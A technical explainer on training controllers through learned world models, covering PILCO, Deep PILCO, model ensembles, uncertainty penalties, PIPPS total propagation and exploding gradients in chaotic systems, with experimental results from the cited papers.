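The first test was a memory task. At each step the environment shows one of three letters, a, b or c, at random. The controller should output 1 at the first b after an a, and 0 at all other times. Any number of c's can come in between, so the controller has to remember whether the last letter other than c was an a. It never receives the correct output, only a pain signal equal to half the size of its error.

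The letters do not depend on the controller's actions, so Hochreiter had the model predict only the pain. The task therefore tests memory and learning from pain, but not whether a gradient can pass through the environment's response to an action.

| Training | Hidden units in the model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Both at once | 3 | 34 of 50 |
| Both at once | 5 | 10 of 20 |
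| Both at once | 6 | 19 of 40 |

The sequential and parallel versions had similar success rates, but the sequential version needed far fewer training steps. Its model trained for 150,000 steps, and its controller then took another 15,000 to 25,000. Successful parallel runs took 480,000 to 700,000 steps on average, and Hochreiter stopped the others at a million. Schmidhuber reports that the parallel version succeeded in 20 of 30 runs.

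In many of the failed runs, the controller had learned everything except to remember. If it always outputs 0 when a b follows a c, it is right in 17 of 18 steps, so the pain does little to push it toward a longer memory. Hochreiter noticed that the weights in failed runs looked like those of successful runs a few hundred thousand steps before success, and thought that many of the failed runs would have succeeded with more time.

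The difficulty probably came partly from the optimiser and data used at the time. In cybertronai's *flip-flop*, a recent re-implementation with a modern optimiser and a model trained on random actions, all ten runs succeeded within seconds. However, the networks were larger, and the task differed slightly because the correct output stays at 1 until the next "a".

### Balancing a pole without velocities

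In the second test, the controller received only the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pain. A trial ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. Here the actions do change later inputs, so the task needs the whole method.

Hochreiter first tried a learned recurrent model. For part of its training, it copied the current position as its prediction of the next one. The pole moves so little in one step that copying gives a small error, but a copy does not depend on the action, so its derivative with respect to the action is zero. Later, at the turning points of a swing, the predicted angle often kept growing for up to eight steps after the real one had begun to shrink. When pain came only at a fall, as a jump from 0 to 0.5, the model predicted a pain of at most 0.2.

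Freezing the model also prevented further training from reducing weights that make derivatives explode. A unit with a feedback weight of 1.2 multiplies its derivative by 1.2 at every step, making it about 9,000 times larger after 50 steps. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, credits Hochreiter's 1991 thesis with the general analysis of vanishing and exploding gradients.

Hochreiter then replaced the learned model with the true equations of motion and differentiated those. The results that follow therefore come from a hand-written differentiable simulator and are little evidence about learned models. Even with exact derivatives, the controller at first learned nothing. It kept the pole up for 7 steps on average, compared with 28 for random pushes. The cause was that the accumulated derivatives changed too slowly. After the controller had caught a pole leaning left and pushed it too far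 to the right, the update was still correcting the weights for the earlier lean to the left.

Hochreiter reset the derivatives to zero every few steps, which shortens the horizon. In runs of 60 trials, resets every 1 to 10 steps gave best average balancing times of 118 to 256 steps. With 12, 15 or 20 steps between resets, the average stayed at 7. He warns that these were too few runs for firm conclusions. In longer runs with resets every 5 or 8 steps, the best averages were mostly between 300 and 1,000 steps, and one controller averaged almost 30,000. Schmidhuber writes that performance improved significantly but the system would not balance the pole indefinitely.

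A learned model can work on this task, but not reliably. In cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, which trains a recurrent controller through a recurrent model over 50 imagined steps, one run in ten reached the target of 1,000 steps at the default settings. Refitting the model to data from the current controller was essential; without it, the controllers balanced for only about 150 steps. Alternating between refitting the model and training the controller falls between Schmidhuber's two schedules. The model is frozen while the controller learns, as in sequential training, but it is refitted as the controller encounters new situations.

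Schmidhuber had more success with a critic on the easier version of the task, in which the controller also receives the velocities. He trained the model's pain outputs to predict the discounted sum of future pain, with separate outputs for the two ends of the track and the two directions of falling. Each of five runs reached a trial of over 30,000 steps within 750 failures. He compares this with an earlier result by Charles Anderson, which took more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps. He still considered both critics and gradient descent through time impractical when an action's consequences come much later.

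### Adjusting a plan instead of a controller

Thrun, Möller and Linden, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also from 1990, use the gradient that reaches an action to change the action itself instead of a controller's weights. They argue that a controller trained through a model lags behind the model, offers only one action where several may be equally good, and needs extensive retraining when the objective changes.

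Their program starts with a plan of N actions and feeds it through a chain of N copies of the model, which predict the reward at each step. It computes the derivative of the total error in reward with respect to every action, shifts the actions slightly to reduce this error, and repeats. It then carries out the first action and plans again, starting from the rest of the old plan. An "experience network", trained on the results of earlier planning, proposes the missing last action. This network resembles a controller, except that planning still corrects its output. As the network improves, planning can become shorter.

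They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a rolling ball. An arm that reduces its distance to the ball at every step trails behind it. With a look-ahead of four steps and extra weight on the later distances, the arm took a short cut to where the ball was going. They then changed the objective so that the arm had to approach from above. It did so without retraining, although they doubled the number of planning iterations. A real arm with a camera behaved similarly.

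Pole balancing was harder because the reward was binary. An accurate model of such a reward is flat on both sides of the jump between its two values, so the gradient shrank toward zero as the model improved. Thrun and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same data with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that smooths the jump. The program took its predictions from the accurate model and its derivatives from the smooth one. Planning four steps ahead then kept the pole balanced for more than 20,000 steps from most starting positions, compared with about 10 under random movements. The method does not account for rewards beyond the end of the plan, and the search can get stuck in a local minimum.

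*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) is a present-day version in which a policy network proposes five three-step plans. The method improves each plan with one gradient step through a learned model, then carries out the first action of the best one. This takes 15 model evaluations per action, compared with 9,216 for a common planner based on random sampling, although the time per action was about the same on the task where this was measured. Across 24 simulated control tasks, its mean score was 20.5% higher than that of BMPC, a strong system that plans by sampling, but when it started from a weaker policy it did not consistently match the sampling planner.

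## PILCO and model uncertainty

The systems of 1989 and 1990 each relied on a single learned model, with no measure of how reliable its predictions were. A network predicts one next state whether its training data contained a hundred similar transitions or none. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO* (probabilistic inference for learning control), attached an uncertainty to every prediction and trained the controller on the range of plausible outcomes. Their controller learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of experience.

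### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which the optimiser steers to where the model's errors lower the predicted cost, as the central weakness of model-based reinforcement learning. Any search over controllers is prone to it. A controller's predicted cost is its true cost plus the model's error. Suppose a thousand controllers all have a true cost of 1, and the model's errors about them are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The controller with the lowest predicted cost will then have a predicted cost of about 0.68, because the search selects the controller with the most favourable error.

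Random trials seldom find the combination of thousands of weights that steers a rollout into a particular flaw in the model. Backpropagation finds it much more efficiently because it computes the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to every weight at once, and that gradient includes the gradient of the model's error.

A controller can exploit errors in a learned model even when it is trained without gradients. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a recurrent network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a controller entirely inside the network's version of the game. They used an evolution strategy, which tests a population of controllers and moves towards the best. In early experiments the controller learned to move so that, in some rollouts, the model's monsters never fired. They made this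 harder by raising a "temperature" that sets how randomly the model samples the next state. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the real game, no better than random movements. At 1.15 it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Part of the gap at 0.1 comes from the model itself, because at that setting the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did.

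*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which one controller scores higher than another in the model but lower in the environment. In the one-number system, the model with a coefficient of 0.4 reverses the ranking of θ = 2 and θ = 2.5.

When data are scarce, many functions fit them, and a model that commits to one is likely to be wrong in regions the data do not cover. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual safeguards against overfitting help little. A validation set measures errors on states like the recorded ones, while policy training steers the controller towards states unlike them.

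### Averaging over plausible models

The remedy in PILCO is to minimise the average cost over all the models that fit the data. The one-number system, s′ = s + 0.5u with u = −θs, shows the effect. One transition with the tiny action −0.01 and a sensor error of 0.006 gave an estimated coefficient of −0.1. If sensor errors typically have that size, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.006/0.01 = 0.6, so the true value of 0.5 is quite plausible. For a single step from s = 1, a coefficient with mean m and variance v gives an expected cost of

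(1 − mθ)² + vθ².

An optimiser that treats the estimate as exact ignores the last term. It chooses θ = −10, where the predicted cost is zero but the true cost is 36. With v = 0.36, the averaged model's best θ is −0.27, where the predicted cost is 0.97 and the true cost is 1.29. The averaged model still gets the direction wrong, but it predicts almost no gain, so the optimiser takes only a small step. A large action lowers the cost under one plausible coefficient and raises it greatly under another, so averaging over both removes the advantage of choosing an action that suits only one.

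The small step also produces better data. Its action has size 0.27, which is large enough to determine the coefficient to within about 0.02. Once the data are good, averaging changes very little. The transition with an action of −0.4 gave an estimate of 0.485 with a standard deviation of 0.015, for which the best θ is 2.060 with averaging and 2.062 without it.

### How PILCO works

PILCO starts with random actions. It then repeats a cycle of fitting a probabilistic model to all the data so far, optimising the controller inside the model until it stops improving, and running the new controller once on the real system.

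The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. PILCO uses one for each state variable, to predict that variable's change over a time step. Before any data arrive, the predicted change at every combination of state and action has mean zero and standard deviation α. A kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs a and b go together:

k(a, b) = α² exp(−½ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²),

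where ℓᵢ is a length-scale for the i-th input. Given recorded changes y, the prediction at a new input has

mean = hᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = α² − hᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹h.

Here h lists the kernel values between the new input and each recorded one, G holds the kernel values among the recorded inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. PILCO chooses α, σ and the length-scales to make the recorded data as probable as possible.

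With α = 1, a single recorded change and negligible noise, the predicted mean at the recorded input equals the recorded change and the standard deviation is zero. One length-scale away, the mean is 61% of the recorded change and the standard deviation is 0.8. Three length-scales away, the mean is about 1% of the recorded change and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, as it would be with no data.

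A rollout in PILCO is a sequence of distributions. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over the initial state. The controller turns this into a joint distribution over states and actions, which PILCO passes through the Gaussian process. The result is not Gaussian, because the process's mean function is nonlinear. PILCO computes the result's exact mean and covariance and carries forward a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, a step called moment matching. The variance of the predicted change has two sources: the model's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs, and the variation in the model's mean prediction across those inputs.

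The cost depends on the distance d to the target, and its width σc is a setting:

c = 1 − exp(−d²/2σc²).

PILCO's cost function is near 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far from it. Its average over a Gaussian state distribution has an exact formula. In one dimension, with a cost width of 0.25 metres, a state predicted 1 metre from the target has an expected cost of 0.999 if its standard deviation is 0.1 metres and 0.85 if it is 1 metre. At the target, the same standard deviations give expected costs of 0.07 and 0.76. Minimising the expected cost therefore favours uncertain states far from the target and predictable ones near it. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes this as automatic exploration, since visiting an uncertain region supplies the missing data.

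The gradient follows the forward recursion for the sensitivity xₜ, except that the "state" is now a mean and a covariance. If pₜ stands for these numbers at step t,

dpₜ/dθ = (∂pₜ/∂pₜ₋₁)(dpₜ₋₁/dθ) + ∂pₜ/∂θ.

For a cart and pole with four state variables, pₜ consists of four means and ten distinct variances and covariances, or 14 numbers in total. Every derivative has an explicit formula, so the gradient can be computed without sampling and has no variance. It is exact for the approximate objective but not for the true one.

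### Seconds of experience

In the main experiment, a cart on a track had to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it in the middle of the track. A linear controller cannot do this. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used a controller with 50 bell-shaped basis functions and limited the force to 10 newtons.

| Task | State variables | Controller parameters | Trials | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up (real) | 4 | 305 | up to 10 | 17.5 s |
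| Cart with double pendulum (simulated) | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle riding (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |
| Stacking a block with a $370 arm (real) | 3 | 16 | about 10 | 50 s |

The unicycle controller stayed upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs. On the cart-pole, PILCO needed at most a tenth of the experience of any of seven earlier methods that learned from scratch, even though two of them only had to balance the pole, not swing it up. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017), by a different group, supports this result. In its tests on a simulated cart-pole, PILCO needed about 16 seconds of experience and had a success rate of 92.5%. The paper also presents Black-DROPS, which searches for a controller without gradients and needed about 20 seconds. PILCO's data efficiency therefore probably comes more from the probabilistic model than from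 the analytic gradient.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty by discarding the variance of the Gaussian process's predictions on a simulated cart-pole and keeping only the mean. Success fell from 94.52% to 0%. The first random trials contained no states near the target, so the model had to extrapolate, and without the variance its arbitrary extrapolations were treated as certain. None of them came near the target, where the cost has a slope, so the gradient vanished, which is not quite the same failure as exploitation of the model's errors. With the variance included, the tails of a wide distribution reach the target and provide a nonzero gradient.

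### What limits PILCO

The Gaussian process becomes slower to use as data accumulate. Fitting it requires inverting a matrix with one row per transition, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of transitions. Moment matching takes time proportional to n²E²D at every step of a rollout, for n transitions, E predicted variables and D inputs. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation after 300 transitions, which is 12 trials of 2.5 seconds at ten actions per second. Passing the distribution forward through a linear approximation of the model's mean around the current state was 5 to 10 times faster than moment matching. But it underestimated the variance and succeeded on the cart-pole only about 83% of the time, compared with about 95% for moment matching.

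A Gaussian also has a single peak. If a pendulum might go up on either side, the matched Gaussian is centred between the two, where the pendulum never is. PILCO handles this by learning controllers that keep the possible trajectories together, which rules out some good solutions. The kernel adds another restriction by assuming smooth dynamics. The systems in the table are smooth enough and have at most 12 state variables, but a foot's velocity changes almost instantly when it strikes the ground.

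PILCO also treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step, although a wrong model is wrong in the same way throughout a rollout. In the one-number system with the uncertain coefficient above, drawing a new coefficient at each of two steps gives the final state half the variance it would have if the same unknown coefficient applied to both.

*Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) keeps the Gaussian process but replaces moment matching with gradients of sampled rollouts, an approach already used in PIPPS. Its method, MC-PILCO, solved the cart-pole in every run by the fifth trial, compared with 42% of runs for PILCO and 86% for Black-DROPS in the same test. In 2025, MC-PILCO was one of four finalists that controlled real hardware in a robotics competition, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*.

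### Deep PILCO

Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (2016), replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 200 units. The uncertainty comes from dropout, which switches off units at random. Each pattern of switched-off units, or mask, gives a slightly different network, and the spread of the networks' predictions approximates the uncertainty about the dynamics. The method draws a set of starting states, called particles, and gives each one its own mask for the whole rollout, so that all of a particle's predictions come from one plausible model.

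On the simulated cart-pole, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials, about 65 seconds of experience, and then settled at a cost of 0.3, compared with PILCO's 0.4. It needed more data than PILCO but less computing time. The first 40 trials took 5.85 hours on a GPU, compared with 20.7 hours for PILCO on a CPU. Without dropout, the network had not learned sensible dynamics even after 75 trials.

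Gal and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian approximation was important to PILCO's success, and tested this by propagating particles without it. The controller swung the pole up, held it for half a second and lost it again, and did not improve in 100 trials. Half the particles went round clockwise and half anticlockwise. Refitting a Gaussian to the particles at every step and drawing new ones from it fixed the problem. When the particles split between upright positions at 0 and 2π, the Gaussian is centred on π, where the pole hangs down. Almost all the new particles have a high cost and a gradient near zero, so the optimiser follows the particles that do not split. The Gaussian approximation, which had looked like a weakness of PILCO, therefore also smooths its gradients.

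### Ensembles and trust regions

Kurutach and colleagues moved to harder problems, controlling six simulated bodies that ranged from a swimmer to a humanoid, with rollouts of 100 or 200 steps. They began with the plain method, which uses one neural network as the model and trains the controller by backpropagation through time, and found it very unstable. Clipping the gradients stopped them from exploding but not from vanishing, and the controllers got stuck in poor local optima. Kurutach and colleagues also object that the method assumes the model's derivatives match the environment's, although the model isn't trained to match them.

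With the same single model, training the controller by trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) gave more stable learning and much better final controllers. TRPO is a likelihood-ratio method that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities.

The controller still exploited the model's errors, however. On the swimmer, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. The next step was to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. At every imagined step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a controller that relies on one network's flaw is soon tested on another network that lacks it. After every five updates, the program checks whether the new controller beats the old one in at least 70% of the networks. If not, it soon stops training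 the controller and collects new data.

Results improved steadily as the number of networks increased from one to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the bodies that were harder to control. The full method matched leading model-free algorithms with about 100 times less data. Using the average of the networks' predictions worked less well, because the average amounts to a single model with its own flaws, and on one task performance fell late in training.

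The result from Kurutach and colleagues is evidence against backpropagating through a learned model over a hundred steps, but not against the method in general. They compared the two kinds of gradient with a single model, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would have helped backpropagation. Their horizon was also four times PILCO's 25 steps, and they didn't use a critic, which would have allowed a shorter one.

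### A driving policy with an uncertainty penalty

When a controller exploits errors in its learned model, new data normally correct them, and DMO and decoupled backpropagation later relied on this. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) could not collect new data for *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, because a half-trained controller cannot practise on a real motorway. They had 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco, with 5,596 car trajectories and about two million transitions. SuperMimic and BlinkMimic later had the same problem when they froze their models.

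The state is the car's position and velocity, plus a small image of the lanes and nearby cars. The action sets the acceleration and the change in steering angle. A convolutional network learns to predict the next state. The policy then trains by backpropagation through the frozen model, using a cost function that penalises getting too close to other cars and, with a smaller weight, touching the lane markings.

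Henaff and colleagues added a second cost, the model's uncertainty. They ran the model under several dropout masks and summed the variances of its outputs. This sum is a differentiable function of the action, so its gradient pushes the policy towards situations like those in the training data. The penalty is zero wherever the uncertainty is no higher than the average on the training data. Unlike PILCO's averaged cost, it never favours an uncertain state, which suits a fixed data set, where no later trial can correct an overly optimistic prediction.

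| Training | Predicted cost | Model uncertainty | Mean distance | Reached the end safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy without the penalty looked better inside the model but crashed in every test. A car that kept its speed and direction succeeded in 16.2% of tests, and a policy that imitated human drivers one step at a time succeeded in 7.3%. The test was somewhat harsher than real traffic because the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react. Longer rollouts greatly improved performance, in contrast to what Kurutach and colleagues found without a penalty.

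Another fault was in the model's derivatives. Traffic is unpredictable, so the model has an extra random input that represents whatever the past does not determine. During training, a second network infers this input from the true next state, so the input can also absorb the effect of the driver's action. The model then predicts well but hardly responds to steering. Henaff and colleagues sometimes drew the input at random during training, so the model had to learn the action's effects from the action itself. This raised the success rate from 71.8% to 74.8%.

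Recent robot systems also use such penalties with likelihood-ratio gradients. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) measures uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces that kind of training on a model of a four-legged robot and shows that a larger penalty brings the imagined reward closer to the simulated one but also lowers it. Short horizons leave less room for exploiting model errors. Spieler and Behnke, whose planner looks only three steps ahead and replans after every action, found little difference between predicted and actual returns on the task they checked.

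## PIPPS and exploding gradients

Model errors are one reason to keep imagined rollouts short. Another is that the gradient can become useless over many steps, even with a perfect model. Kurutach and colleagues ran into this instability in their 100-step rollouts, and Gal and colleagues could not train a controller to keep a pole balanced using particles until they refitted a Gaussian to the particles at every step. In 2018, a group that included Rasmussen, one of PILCO's inventors, traced such failures to chaos.

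### The product of Jacobians

In the forward recursion for the gradient, the sensitivity of the state to the controller's parameters picks up a factor Mₜ = Aₜ + BₜKₜ at every step. Written out in full, the recursion is

xₜ = Mₜ₋₁…M₂M₁B₀P₀ + Mₜ₋₁…M₂B₁P₁ + … + Bₜ₋₁Pₜ₋₁.

The effect of the first action therefore passes through t − 1 Jacobians before it reaches state t. If the state is a single number and every Jacobian is 1.1, the product over 50 steps is about 117, and with 1.5 it is about 6 × 10⁸, so the gradient explodes. With 0.9 the product is about 0.005, so the gradient vanishes.

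The factor M depends on the controller as well as the environment. In the one-number system, M = 1 − 0.5θ. A controller with θ = 0.2 gives M = 0.9. One with θ = −0.2 pushes the object away from the target and gives 1.1, and one with θ = 5 overshoots so far that M is −1.5. A good controller can therefore keep the gradient from exploding even when the machine is unstable, like the reversing truck, but an untrained one usually does not.

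A vanishing gradient is sometimes correct, because a controller that corrects disturbances makes early ones irrelevant. It is harmful when an early event matters much later. In Hochreiter's flip-flop task, the controller has to remember a letter for many steps, so the gradient factor along the path that carries the letter must stay close to 1.

Prediction errors grow in a similar way. Song, Wang and Li (2026) give a worst-case bound in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*. If the model errs by at most ε per step and stretches differences between states by a factor of at most L, the error after k steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). Over 50 steps this is about 1,164ε for L = 1.1 and less than 10ε for L = 0.9.

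### Why an exact gradient can be useless

In an unstable linear system, the state explodes along with the gradient, so the problem is visible in the cost. A nonlinear system can keep its state bounded while tiny differences between trajectories grow exponentially. This sensitivity to initial conditions is the defining property of chaos.

A standard example of exploding gradients is a state between 0 and 1 that follows s′ = 2s when s is below one half and s′ = 2(1 − s) when it is above. The slope is 2 or −2 at every step, so after 50 steps the derivative of the final state with respect to the first is about plus or minus 10¹⁵. The final state is still between 0 and 1, so the derivative, though exact, predicts the effect only of changes to the first state smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵. If an optimiser takes a larger step, the final state is unrelated to the prediction.

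Averaging over random starts does not make the pathwise gradient usable. Suppose the starting state is a parameter θ near 0.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the return is the state after 50 steps. The average return is almost exactly 0.5 whatever θ is, so the true gradient is almost zero. The pathwise samples are huge positive and negative numbers that cancel on average, but it would take about 10³² of them to reduce the standard error to 0.1. The likelihood-ratio estimator uses only the return, which never exceeds 1. With a baseline of 0.5, its samples have a standard deviation of about 3, so about 800 samples give the same standard error.

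Gradients explode only if the sensitivity to small changes recurs. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, describes a simulated chain that bounces off a wall once and flies away. The gradients from slightly different launches spread apart at first, but the spread then stops growing, so one bounce can make a gradient large without making the system chaotic.

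If the environment is chaotic, a learned model can have exploding gradients because it reproduces the chaos accurately. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Mikhaeil and colleagues that a recurrent network's loss gradients always diverge if the network produces chaotic dynamics.

### PILCO with particles

*PIPPS* (probabilistic inference for particle-based policy search; Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) changed as little of PILCO as possible. It kept the Gaussian process and the controller with 50 basis functions but replaced moment matching with particles, drawing each particle's next state from the Gaussian process's prediction. Particles work with almost any model.

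The pathwise gradient through these particles was unreliable. On the simulated cart-pole, Parmas and colleagues shifted the controller's parameters in a random direction and computed the gradient from 1,000 particles at each point. The gradient was well behaved at the starting point, but after a shift of 1.5 its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have needed about 400 million particles.

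With the random seed fixed, the gradient was the exact derivative of the average cost of those 1,000 particles. A plot of that cost nevertheless looked smooth, because its ripples were very steep but too small to see. The slope measured over a larger distance, which ignores the ripples, agreed with the likelihood-ratio gradient. The cost averaged over infinitely many particles is therefore probably smooth, and the pathwise gradient follows the ripples instead of the trend.

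Parmas and colleagues found that the main obstacle for particles was the variance of the gradient, which changes the explanation for moment matching's success. Gal and colleagues had thought that it helped by smoothing away local minima. Refitting a Gaussian to the particles at every step did also remove the ripples.

Their own likelihood-ratio estimator differs from the usual one. The controller is deterministic, and the randomness comes from the model's predictions. The probability of the next state depends on θ through the action, so each step contributes

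(remaining cost − baseline) × d log p(next state)/dθ.

The likelihood-ratio gradient uses the model's derivatives for one step only and never multiplies Jacobians together. To reduce the variance further, Parmas and colleagues weight each sampled state by how likely each of the other particles would have been to produce it. At the shifted point, the variance of the pathwise gradient was between 10⁸ and 10¹⁵, more than a million times that of the alternatives.

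### Total propagation

The pathwise gradient is still the better estimator over short stretches. If two estimators are independent and both correct on average, the best weighted average gives each a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance:

k_LR = (1/σ²_LR) / (1/σ²_LR + 1/σ²_RP),

where LR stands for likelihood ratio and RP for reparameterised, or pathwise. In the two-step example from the first section, the standard deviations were 2.6 and 0.17, so the likelihood-ratio estimate would get a weight of 0.4%. If chaos raised the pathwise figure to 1,000, the likelihood-ratio estimate would get more than 99.99%.

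Weighting two gradients for the whole rollout would waste the accurate short stretches of the pathwise one. The total propagation algorithm therefore combines them at every step of the backward pass. It first simulates all the particles forwards. Then, starting from the last step and moving back, it does the following:

1. It adds the cost of the current step to each particle's remaining cost.
2. It estimates in two ways how the remaining cost depends on the mean and spread of the distribution that produced the current state. The pathwise estimate multiplies the derivative from the step after by the Jacobian. The likelihood-ratio estimate uses the remaining cost itself.
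3. It converts both estimates into gradients for the controller's parameters and measures their variance across the particles.
4. It adds the weighted average of the two gradients to the total, and passes the same weighted average of the derivatives from operation 2 back to the step before.

When the pathwise derivative becomes erratic, the likelihood-ratio estimate replaces most of it, and the pathwise calculation continues from the combined value. This adds little computation because the two estimators share the terms that take the longest to compute. Even at the shifted point, where the full pathwise gradient was unusable, including pathwise derivatives over short stretches reduced the variance by 10–50% compared with the likelihood-ratio estimator alone, for batches of up to 250 particles.

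The table gives the share of 100 learning runs that succeeded, with 300 particles per gradient. The noise column lists the factor multiplying the variance of the sensor noise. A factor of 1 corresponds to errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree.

| Task | Noise | PILCO | Pathwise | Likelihood-ratio | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, angle cost | 0.01 | 88% | 69% | 57% | 82% |
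| Cart-pole, angle cost | 1 | 79% | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, angle cost | 4 | 70% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Cart-pole, angle cost | 16 | 1% | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Cart-pole, tip cost | 0.01 | 92% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Cart-pole, tip cost | 1 | 73% | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| Unicycle | low | 91% | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The pathwise gradient often succeeded on the angle cost, so gradients explode only in some regions of parameter space. The likelihood-ratio estimator did badly at low noise because its particles lie so close together that the differences in their costs provide little information. Increasing the variance of the model's noise 100-fold raised total propagation's success rate in the first row to 96%.

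PILCO remained clearly better on the tip cost, its original cost function. The tip cost lets the pole swing up on either side, and moment matching forces the controller to choose one. The angle cost allows only one direction. A follow-up, *Total stochastic gradient algorithms and applications in reinforcement learning* (2019), acknowledges that PIPPS needed the changed cost for reliable results.

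Parmas and colleagues found that total propagation still succeeded in 93% of runs when they ignored model uncertainty and kept only the noise. This conflicts with PILCO's account of model uncertainty, since discarding the variance in PILCO had reduced success to zero. They suspect that the Gaussian process itself protects the controller, because it predicts that nothing changes far from any data, so a controller can make progress only where data exist.

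### The spectrum of the Jacobian

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same behaviour with exact derivatives. They studied Ant, a four-legged body controlled by a neural network in the differentiable simulator Brax. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, although the loss averaged over random seeds looked smooth. Gradients through learned optimisers and simulations of packed disks behaved similarly.

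Metz and colleagues diagnose exploding gradients from the spectrum of M, the Jacobian of one step with the controller included. The spectrum is the set of the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it preserves. If many eigenvalues have a size above 1, the product probably explodes. They compared a randomly initialised controller with a copy whose weights they had multiplied by 0.01. The original had many eigenvalues above 1 and its gradients exploded, while the copy's eigenvalues were mostly close to 1 and its gradients did not explode. The physics was the same in both cases, so the result extends the one-number example to a system with many dimensions.

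A product of matrices can grow even if none of its factors has a large eigenvalue, so single-step eigenvalues can miss this growth. The matrices with rows (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, but their product has an eigenvalue of 4. Metz and colleagues therefore also tracked the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product, which grew exponentially for the unstable controller. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* recommends a more direct test that compares the variance of the pathwise gradient with that of a likelihood-ratio or other zeroth-order estimator at the horizon in use.

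### Truncation

The simplest remedy is to stop the gradient after a fixed number of steps, as Hochreiter did with his resets in 1990. Metz and colleagues trained the Ant on runs of 400 steps. When they backpropagated through all 400, they found no useful controller despite an extensive search over settings. When they blocked the gradient at very short intervals, the Ant learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of intermediate intervals.

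Truncation biases the gradient because it omits every effect that takes longer than the interval to appear. In the truck problem, for example, the loss is computed only at the dock, so blocking the gradient ten steps before the end would leave all earlier steering signals with no gradient. A critic can estimate the reward beyond the cut, which is how Dreamer uses short rollouts.

### Clipping

Gradient clipping prevents huge steps by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length, but Parmas and colleagues point out that it cannot help if the gradient's direction is random. Metz and colleagues tried many combinations of clipping strength and learning rate on the Ant, and none worked. The likelihood-ratio method PPO easily beat all their gradient-based attempts.

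Clipping can work if only a few samples are bad. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) trains a humanoid robot's controller through the exact derivatives of a contact simulator. When the robot's feet cross, a single control step can amplify the gradient by a factor of up to 3.6 × 10⁸, so the gradient can explode even without a long chain of steps. Such samples are rare, but one is enough to determine the batch average, and clipping that average would not correct its direction.

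Lu and Chen instead clip each sample's gradient separately, relative to the median size in the batch, at every step of the backward pass. Without this, training diverged or stalled. With it, their controller took 1.5 minutes to pass the score that PPO reached in 6 hours on the same engine. This supersedes Metz and colleagues' advice to use black-box methods, at least for motion tracking, where the reward almost always points towards the reference motion. The drawback is again bias, because clipping changes the average gradient.

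### Combining estimators at scale

Total propagation measures variances across particles for every parameter of the controller, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Parmas, Seno and Aoki (2023), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Scalable Composite Policy Gradient Estimators*, therefore measure them at a different point in the computation and weight each coordinate separately. They call this method Total Propagation X and added it to Dreamer. Dreamer alone failed with long imagined rollouts, but with Total Propagation X it worked reliably and needed only slightly more computation.

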